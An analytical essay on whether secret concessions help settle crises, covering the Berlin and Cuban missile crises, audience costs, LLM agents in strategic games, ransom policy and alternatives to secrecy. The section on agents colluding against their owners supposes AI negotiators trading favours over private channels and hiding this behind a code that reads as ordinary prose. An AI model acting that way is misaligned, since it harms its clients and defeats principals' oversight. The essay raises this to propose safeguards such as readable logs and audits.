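A secret concession can settle a crisis only if the other side believes it. The theory of audience costs gives some reason for doubt, since a leader who breaks a private promise faces no public punishment. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, tested how seriously the White House took private statements, using more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when Khrushchev repeatedly threatened Western access to West Berlin.

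In their preprint, *Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min used 3,977 State Department cables as a record of what Soviet officials said in private, and 10,715 translated broadcasts and press releases as a record of what they said in public. They used 3,726 White House documents to assess how resolved American officials thought the Soviets were. They divided the documents into passages of about 300 words, read a sample for signs that the Soviets were willing to use force, and trained a statistical model on that sample to classify the rest. They also used *New York Times* reports to identify 91 hostile acts, 81 of which involved stopping or detaining military traffic.

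They then estimated how one additional signal of each kind changed the number of White House documents expressing concern about Soviet resolve, which averaged about 2.5 a week. The following estimates count only statements by high-ranking Soviet officials, and adjust for elections, other military disputes and the change of president in 1961:

| Soviet signal | Immediate change | Long-run change |
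|---|---|---|
| Hostile act | +4.5% | +11.6% |
| Private statement | +2.1% | +5.4% |
| Public statement | +1.1% | +2.8% |

The estimates for public statements are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Katagiri and Min argue that public statements are harder to interpret because they address several audiences at once. A speech meant to reassure East Germany, for example, may sound like a threat in Washington.

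The study's main weakness is that it relies on timing. Private threats and White House concern might have risen in the same week because the same event caused both. American diplomats also chose which conversations to report, so the cables may have left out much of the empty talk that the broadcasts included. The study also covers only threats, not concessions. A government that believes a false threat may give something up unnecessarily, but one that believes a false promise may withdraw its missiles and get nothing in return.

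Framel (2023), in *Assessing Credibility*, concludes that Kennedy and Khrushchev had trouble making themselves believed during the missile crisis, both in public and in private. Each knew the other might bluff in private, but still thought private messages were closer to the other's real position than public ones. Framel also describes a meeting in May 1972, the day after President Nixon spoke to the Soviet people on television. Nixon told the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to "rely on what I say in private channel".

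Survey evidence is slightly more favourable to public statements. In *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2024), Makito Takei asked 1,203 Americans about international crises whose details varied at random. Both public and private threats made respondents think a country was more likely to stand firm, and public threats had a slightly larger effect. The effect of a public threat also depended on domestic conditions in the country making it, which Takei takes as a sign of audience costs.

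The survey and the Berlin study may measure different things, since the survey respondents read a short description of one crisis, while White House officials had to pick out the real threats from thousands of pages of Soviet statements. Both studies suggest that people take private messages seriously, so a secret offer has a reasonable chance of being believed. But neither study measured whether the two sides went on to settle.

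### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers can run the same crisis many times with AI agents, which they cannot do with presidents. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), pairs of agents chose each round whether to attack or do nothing. An agent did best if it alone attacked and worst if only the other did. Both did better if neither attacked than if both did. The game ended after any attack or after ten rounds, but the agents did not know the round limit.

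Chupilkin ran 80 games in each condition, 20 with each of four models. Without messages, 65% of the games ended in conflict. When the agents could post messages that both could read, 42.5% did. The results by model are very uneven:

| Model | Conflict without messages | Conflict with messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 0% |

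Almost all of the improvement came from Gemini and GPT-5 Mini. Without messages, 51 games ended in the first round, compared with 33 when messages were allowed. Each condition had only one more conflict after that, so the whole difference arose in the first round. But by Chupilkin's description, agents could not read each other's messages until the second round. They must have held back because they expected to be able to talk, or because writing a message affected their own choice. The experiment is therefore better evidence that having a channel helps than that what the agents said over it did.

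In another condition, Chupilkin told the agents that the game would last exactly ten rounds, and all 80 games ended in conflict. Many agents reasoned that attacking would benefit them in the last round, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the start. The same reasoning could undermine a secret concession, because each side stays silent partly because it values future dealings. Agents that knew when those dealings would end might reveal the secret early.

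Payne (2026) simulated more detailed nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played national leaders in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then separately chose what they would actually do. They had thirty options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. Payne suggests that training may have left the models able to escalate but not to give in, or that the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

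Secrecy could help only if the second explanation is right. One passage hints that it is. Claude justified escalating by writing that accepting its rival's gains "would trigger cascade effects globally", so it seems to have been worried about onlookers, although no other country was playing. But Payne's simulation cannot show whether Claude would have conceded in secret. The players chose their actions privately, but each then saw what the other had done, and there was no third party from whom they could both hide a concession. Every game also produced a winner, whereas a trade like Kennedy's can leave both sides better off than fighting.

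*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, September 2026) tested communication on a much larger scale, though with small models. In the study, 19,200 pairs of agents played ten rounds of one of four simple games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In half the pairs, each agent sent the other a one-sentence message before every move. The messages were cheap talk, meaning that sending them did not reduce the sender's payoff or bind the sender.

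The study measured how often agents changed their action from one round to the next. Messages reduced the rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. Two models, Qwen and Granite, accounted for most of the drop, because without messages they switched back and forth on more than 90% of moves. The rate fell by only 14.5 percentage points for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon, the other two models.

An agent that acts consistently is easier to predict, but it could just as easily keep refusing to settle. Lorè and colleagues found that messages raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. This is encouraging, but the agents only chose between two fixed actions and never had to negotiate terms.

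In all three studies, the players are the only parties. Chupilkin calls the agents' messages public because both agents can read them, but for studying secret concessions they count as private, since no voter or ally sees them. The experiments by Chupilkin and by Lorè and colleagues compare private talk with silence. A test of secrecy would have to compare private talk with talk in front of an audience. All the models are also weaker than the best available in December 2026. Given how much the four models in Chupilkin's experiment differed, newer ones could behave quite differently.

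### An experiment with an outside audience

To test whether secrecy helps AI agents settle, an experiment would need a third party that can punish a concession, and would have to vary what that party sees. The even contest from the bargaining model could serve as the basis:

1. Agents D and S have twenty messages in which to divide a prize worth 1. If they fail to agree, they fight, and each gets 0.4.
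2. Any agreement must include an embarrassing promise by D, which has no value in itself but costs D 0.25 if the audience learns of it.
3. In some games the audience sees every agreement in full. In others, it has a 30% chance of learning about the promise, and in the rest it never does.
4. In half of the games in each group, the audience can also read the agents' messages during the talks, with any mention of the promise removed where it is meant to be secret.

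With these numbers, the bargaining model predicts that the agents will fail to settle when the audience sees everything but can settle when the chance of exposure is 30%. If the agents settled equally often in both cases, that would be evidence against the claim that secrecy helps. The fourth step separates the effect of hiding the concession from that of negotiating in private. These effects cannot be separated in the 1962 case because Kennedy did both.

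The experimenters should also run games in which D loses nothing by making the promise, even if the audience learns of it. If the agents still settled more often when the promise was secret, they would be reacting to the idea of secrecy and not to what D would lose from exposure. The experimenters would need about 93 games per condition for each model, compared with the 20 Chupilkin ran, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in settlements from 50% to 70%.

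If the experimenters set a fixed penalty, the experiment would show only whether agents respond to it. In a more realistic version, people would play the audience and decide whether to punish D. They would see that the crisis had ended and could guess why, so they might punish D for a concession they only suspected, or forgive one that had avoided a fight. D's principal should be able to read its agent's full log throughout, so that the agent could not improve its results by hiding the promise from its own side.

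## The case against secret concessions, and substitutes for them

Even if secrecy helps leaders settle a crisis, governments might be better off without it. Secret concessions can harm people outside the talks, lead the public to draw the wrong lesson from the crisis, and keep voters and legislators from judging what a leader did. They may also encourage rivals to make threats.

### The cost to Turkey

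Kennedy did not ask Turkey's government before he traded away the missiles it had agreed to host. Nur Bilge Criss argues in *Strategic Nuclear Missiles in Turkey* that this failure to consult harmed the alliance more than the trade itself did. Prime Minister İnönü had kept Turkey out of the Second World War by skilful diplomacy. Criss thinks he might have offered up the missiles himself, for the sake of world peace, if Kennedy had approached him soon after announcing the crisis on 22 October. By the time Kennedy thought of talking to the Turks, Khrushchev had demanded the missiles' removal and Turkey had publicly refused.

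The best reply is that the settlement left Turkey safer. In February 1961 a congressional committee warned that the Soviet Union would probably destroy the Jupiter sites in its first attack. On 27 October 1962 Kennedy told his advisers that the Turks faced great danger in the coming week, so they had as much reason as anyone to want a settlement.

The missiles also left at about the time the Turkish government had once suggested. According to Criss, Rusk raised the idea of withdrawal with Turkey's foreign minister, Selim Sarper, in Ankara in May 1961. Sarper objected that parliament had only just approved Turkey's share of the costs, and that morale would suffer if the missiles left before Polaris submarines reached the Mediterranean, which would not be until spring 1963. In December 1962, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962), McNamara told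 the Turkish defence minister that the Jupiters were "obsolete" and offered Turkish officials a part in choosing the Polaris missiles' targets. *Pot Pie Withdrawal* concludes that the removal caused no serious rift between the two countries.

Turkey probably gained more than it lost, but it was unusually well placed to ask for compensation because its generals could have delayed the dismantling. An ally without that power might have received nothing. When word of the trade leaked, Turkey lost some of its trust in the alliance.

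### Whether the secret taught a false lesson

Leslie Gelb, a former president of the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in an essay excerpted in RealClearHistory's *JFK Didn't Give an Inch. Or Did He?* (2021) that the hidden trade distorted American foreign policy for decades. The public believed that Kennedy had given up nothing and had forced Khrushchev to retreat through strength and willpower, so later presidents had to match a standard of toughness that Kennedy himself had never met. In *Lessons From the Cuban Missile Crisis*, an interview with Gwertzman, Gelb said he thought this pressure was still making sensible compromises harder to reach on Iran and the Taliban. Kornbluh likewise thinks the false account encouraged reliance on force over negotiation.

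Vietnam is the main example. Lyndon Johnson, then vice president, had called the Jupiters "not worth a damn" on 27 October 1962, though minutes later he compared an open trade to appeasement. The historian Max Holland argues in History News Network's *What Did LBJ Know About the Cuban Missile Crisis?* that Johnson never learned of the deal. When Charles Peters, the founding editor of the *Washington Monthly*, asked McNamara about this, McNamara said he had never told Johnson. In Holland's account, Johnson therefore believed that American power, expertly applied, could make a Communist leader back down, and this belief helped keep him from seriously considering the concessions that a settlement in Vietnam would have required. Peters also thinks the public took "Don't blink" as the lesson of the crisis, which did much to build support for the war in 1964 and 1965.

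But several of the men who advised Johnson to escalate knew about the trade. McNamara, Rusk and Bundy had all helped Kennedy settle the message to Dobrynin, and all three supported the bombing of North Vietnam in 1965. *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Dobbs, 2008) cites the historian Eliot Cohen, who argued that success in Cuba convinced McNamara and others that they had mastered crisis management. They then used air strikes to signal to Hanoi, much as Kennedy had used the blockade to signal to Moscow. Clark Clifford, who later replaced McNamara as defence secretary, remembered the same overconfidence. McNamara had organised the removal of the American missiles, so he was not misled by ignorance of the trade.

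Holland concedes that knowing the truth might not have changed Johnson's decisions. He thinks nothing about the missile crisis could have overcome Johnson's sense in February 1965 that the Communist powers were testing him. His stronger claim is that in early 1966, when American force was plainly not working, knowing about Kennedy's private deal might have made Johnson more willing to look for a face-saving way out. That is plausible, but Johnson's secret recordings, the best guide to his private thinking, contain only a few references to the missile crisis.

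Leaders also seem to have kept believing the myth after the truth came out. In October 2002, thirteen years after Sorensen admitted the trade, President George W. Bush cited Kennedy's example in a speech making the case against Iraq. As Dobbs points out, Bush left out that Kennedy had resisted advisers who wanted a military strike, a fact that had been public for decades.

Sestanovich (2012), in *Of Myths and Missiles*, answers Gelb more directly, arguing that the lesson was largely true. In his account, Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba was a public compromise, and Khrushchev retreated because he feared an American attack. Sestanovich relies partly on the claim that Khrushchev told his colleagues he would back down before he heard the offer on Turkey. The Presidium notes support this claim but do not prove it.

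The secret probably gave Johnson and the public a distorted picture, but there is little evidence that it changed any particular decision. The attack on Stevenson wasn't needed to keep Kennedy's promise secret, and it may have done more damage than the secrecy because it led readers to see even suggesting a trade as appeasement.

### What voters and legislators could not judge

Americans elected a new Congress nine days after Khrushchev announced his retreat. Some voters would have admired the trade and others would have been furious, but none could take it into account because it was secret. Members of Congress could ask questions, but they got false answers.

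Turkish voters knew even less. Criss found that in 1959 their government kept the agreement to station the Jupiters secret, and that the press usually called the missiles "rockets" and rarely mentioned that they were nuclear. In March 1963, according to the National Security Archive, the American ambassador thought Turkey's government might be able to approve replacing the missiles without going to parliament. If so, Turkey's legislators could not have voted on the removal, even if they suspected a trade.

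Secrecy can harm the negotiators too. Bjola (2014), in *Secret Diplomacy and the “Dirty Hand” Problem*, notes that it can undermine public confidence in leaders and make negotiators overestimate what they can carry out once the public learns of the deal. Commentators have often cited this as a reason the 1993 Oslo agreement between Israel and the Palestinians failed.

In defence of secrecy, voters can accept a practice without knowing about each use of it. They elect presidents knowing that some negotiations will be private, just as they accept that spies exist. What they need is some rule about when secrecy is justified. Bjola suggests asking four questions:

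1. How serious and how likely is the harm that secret talks might prevent?
2. Have the negotiators decided in advance which lines they will not cross?
3. Could an open channel do the job?
4. Could the way they conduct the secret talks make matters worse?

Kennedy's promise easily passes the first test, since the harm at stake was nuclear war. It does fairly well on the second, because he offered one specific thing and refused to sign anything. It is doubtful on the third if he really was prepared to accept a public trade proposed by the United Nations. It does badly on the fourth, because keeping the secret led officials to lie to Congress.

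That last problem shows the limit of this defence. Voters might well accept a president who declines to discuss his negotiations, but it is much harder to argue that they have accepted false testimony. False testimony leaves legislators uninformed and confident that there is nothing more to ask.

### Whether quiet concessions invite threats

A government that is known to concede in private may find itself threatened more often. Suppose a rival gains 10 if a threat succeeds, and making the threat costs it 4 either way. If p is the chance that the target concedes, the rival expects to gain

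10p − 4.

At p = 60%, the rival's expected payoff from making the threat is 2, so the threat is worth making. At p = 30% it is −1, and the rival does better to keep quiet. The threat is worth making only if p is above 40%. If a leader would concede 60% of the time in secret but only 30% of the time in public, the rival gains from threatening only when the concession can be secret.

Giving up secret concessions could therefore prevent some crises, but it would also make the remaining ones harder to settle. Suppose that with secret concessions there are ten crises in some period, each with a 5% risk of war. The expected number of wars is

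10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

Without them there are only four crises. If each now has a 15% risk of war, the expected number is

4 × 0.15 = 0.6,

which is worse. If the risk rises only to 10%, it is

4 × 0.10 = 0.4,

which is better. The two policies are equal at 12.5%. Giving up secret concessions reduces the number of wars only if the number of crises falls by a larger factor than the risk in each one rises. Even at 15% a government might think the change worthwhile, since it would face six fewer crises and make fewer concessions, but it would be accepting more war to get them.

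Nobody knows the real numbers, and the 1962 Cuban missile crisis is little help in estimating them. Khrushchev first publicly demanded the removal of the Jupiter missiles on 27 October, after the blockade had begun, so he probably did not send missiles to Cuba in the hope of a secret trade.

### What ransom payments suggest

Kidnapping provides more evidence, because governments have followed different policies on ransom for decades. Since 1973 the United States has officially refused to make concessions to terrorists who take hostages, partly to discourage them from taking more. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, describes research by RAND, an American policy institute, that found the evidence for this deterrent effect "meager and unconvincing". The research found little correlation between a government's negotiating policy and whether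 further kidnappings followed.

Jenkins suggests that kidnappers may not know about a no-concessions policy, may not believe it, or may not care, because a hostage can also bring them publicity or protection from attack. Disbelief is the most relevant of these to secret concessions. When hostages came home without a ransom, terrorists elsewhere sometimes assumed that the announced release or rescue was a cover for a secret payment. They had some reason for suspicion, since the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free Americans held in Lebanon while its public policy was to concede nothing. If a government sometimes makes secret concessions, rivals may doubt even its genuine refusals.

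New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) counted at least 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. It found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens they took:

| Country | Policy on ransom | Hostages taken |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Refuses | 225 |
| Italy | Makes concessions | 148 |
| France | Has paid ransoms | 143 |
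| United Kingdom | Refuses | 137 |

Hostages fared much worse when their governments refused to make concessions. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. Some of that gap must reflect these groups' particular hostility to the United States and Britain. The totals are also hard to compare without knowing how many people from each country were living or travelling in dangerous places.

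Other research has found that concessions encourage kidnapping. A 2016 study by Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler compared groups of countries that differed in how often they conceded, and estimated that terrorists' negotiating successes between 2001 and 2013 led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings. Its findings differ from New America's partly because it followed changes over time, while New America compared national totals. The evidence doesn't settle whether refusing concessions deters kidnapping.

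There is a similar argument about ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment. The British government plans to ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying. Goodwin's *The UK’s Ransomware Strategy* (2026) reports that 60% of consultation respondents believed the ban would deter attacks on these organisations. Jamie MacColl, quoted in RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025), doubts this because he thinks most cybercriminals are opportunists who will not adjust their business to a limited British ban. He thinks it would probably take a full ban to get their attention. PYMNTS's *Governments Weigh Ransomware Payment Bans as Hackers Grow Bolder* (2026) still described the ban as planned in July 2026, so there are no results yet.

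Refusing to make concessions could work better against states than against kidnappers and hackers, because a rival government studies its opponent for years and would probably notice a change in policy. But it would also have to believe the change was real. An AI agent with a public log could make that easier to believe, though officials could still concede in person.

### Agents that collude against their owners

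Private channels between AI agents may exclude an agent's own principal, a danger that Kennedy did not face to the same degree. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) found that most of the models tested would accept a secret advantage openly described as unfair to others.

Two AI agents that often negotiate with each other for different clients could use a private channel to trade favours. One could accept poor terms for today's client in return for favourable terms for a later one. Both agents would appear successful on average, and today's client would see only a disappointing result, which the agent could blame on a tough opponent. Even if the agents weren't hostile to anyone, it would be enough that their training rewarded them for reaching agreements and nobody checked how they did it.

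A log that the principal can read is the natural safeguard, but two agents could still deceive their principals by developing a code that reads like ordinary diplomatic prose. A president who suspected this might reasonably forbid his agent any private channel, but then he couldn't use one for authorised concessions either.

### Four substitutes

Governments could keep some of the benefits of secrecy in other ways. The table shows what each substitute would keep hidden and how far it would address the objections.

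| Substitute | What stays hidden | Harm to absent parties | False lesson | Accountability | Inviting threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mediator's proposal | Who suggested the terms | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |
| Disclosure after a fixed period | The concession, until the date | No | Partly | Partly | Very little |
| A closed audit confirming authorisation | The concession | No | No | Partly | No |
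| Open compensation | Why the party is losing something | Partly | No | No | Very little |

One substitute for a secret concession is a public proposal from a mediator. The plan to have the UN propose the missile trade would have spared Kennedy some of the embarrassment of an open deal. The public would have seen both sides give something up, and Turkey could have objected before the US removed the missiles. Leaders would also concede less readily than in secret, which would make threats less attractive to their rivals. However, every other rival could see any concession they did make.

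Mediation is usually slow and can be thankless. In a talk reported in the Fletcher Russia and Eurasia Program's *Secrecy and Mediation in the Russo‑Ukrainian War*, the scholar Mikhail Troitskiy warned about talks that are publicly known but whose content is secret. Either side can retreat without embarrassment, and the mediator takes the blame because it cannot say who is obstructing. For example, a Russian idea of swapping occupied land in southern Ukraine for unoccupied parts of the Donbas reportedly interested Kyiv before Moscow withdrew it. Troitskiy recommends early public steps that are hard to reverse, such as a temporary ceasefire, along with confidential briefings for legislators and allies. There was no time for most of these steps on 27 October 1962, so a government that wants a mediator in a fast crisis has to prepare the text and the contact beforehand, as Kennedy apparently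 did.

Secret concessions could be disclosed after a fixed period, but the length of that period is hard to choose. A two-year limit would have revealed the Jupiter trade in late October 1964, in time for Johnson's main decisions on Vietnam but days before a presidential election in which Kennedy would have expected to be running. A five-year limit would have protected Kennedy through that election, but Johnson would already have had about half a million troops in Vietnam. A longer delay avoids more of the harm from exposure but makes the truth less useful to people who need to learn from it.

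Official deadlines for releasing records also slip. Dobbs estimated in 2008 that less than half of the American records on the crisis were public, and in 2023 the agreement with Turkey on removing the Jupiters was still classified. Even when the truth comes out, people may not accept it. When Peters told Charles Bartlett about the trade, Bartlett did not believe him, although Bartlett had co-written the article that attacked Stevenson for suggesting one. A short official statement of the terms, released automatically, would probably work better than opening thousands of files and waiting for historians to find them.

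**A closed audit.** An auditor could confirm that the principal had approved everything its agent agreed to, without revealing the terms. This is the best answer to collusion, and it gives legislators some assurance that elected leaders are in charge. The auditor should issue the same confirmation after every negotiation, so that it doesn't reveal whether there was a secret term. But Kennedy's deal would have passed this audit even if it was unfair to Turkey or unwise, because the audit checks only authorisation.

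**Open compensation.** Washington compensated Turkey with submarine patrols, aircraft and a reversal of planned aid cuts. It could have been more open about the sums, which General Wood had orders not to mention. More seriously, Turkey was bargaining without knowing what its agreement was worth. It wanted a third squadron of F-104s, and what the Americans promised is still unknown. If Foreign Minister Erkin had known that Kennedy had given Moscow a deadline, he could have asked for much more. Compensation can make up for some of an absent party's loss, but that party cannot judge whether the compensation is fair if it does not know why it is receiving it.

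A government could combine the last three and still keep a promise like Kennedy's secret for a few years, while compensating the ally that the promise hurt and giving legislators some assurance. That would do almost nothing to discourage threats, because the rival would know from the first day that its threat had worked.
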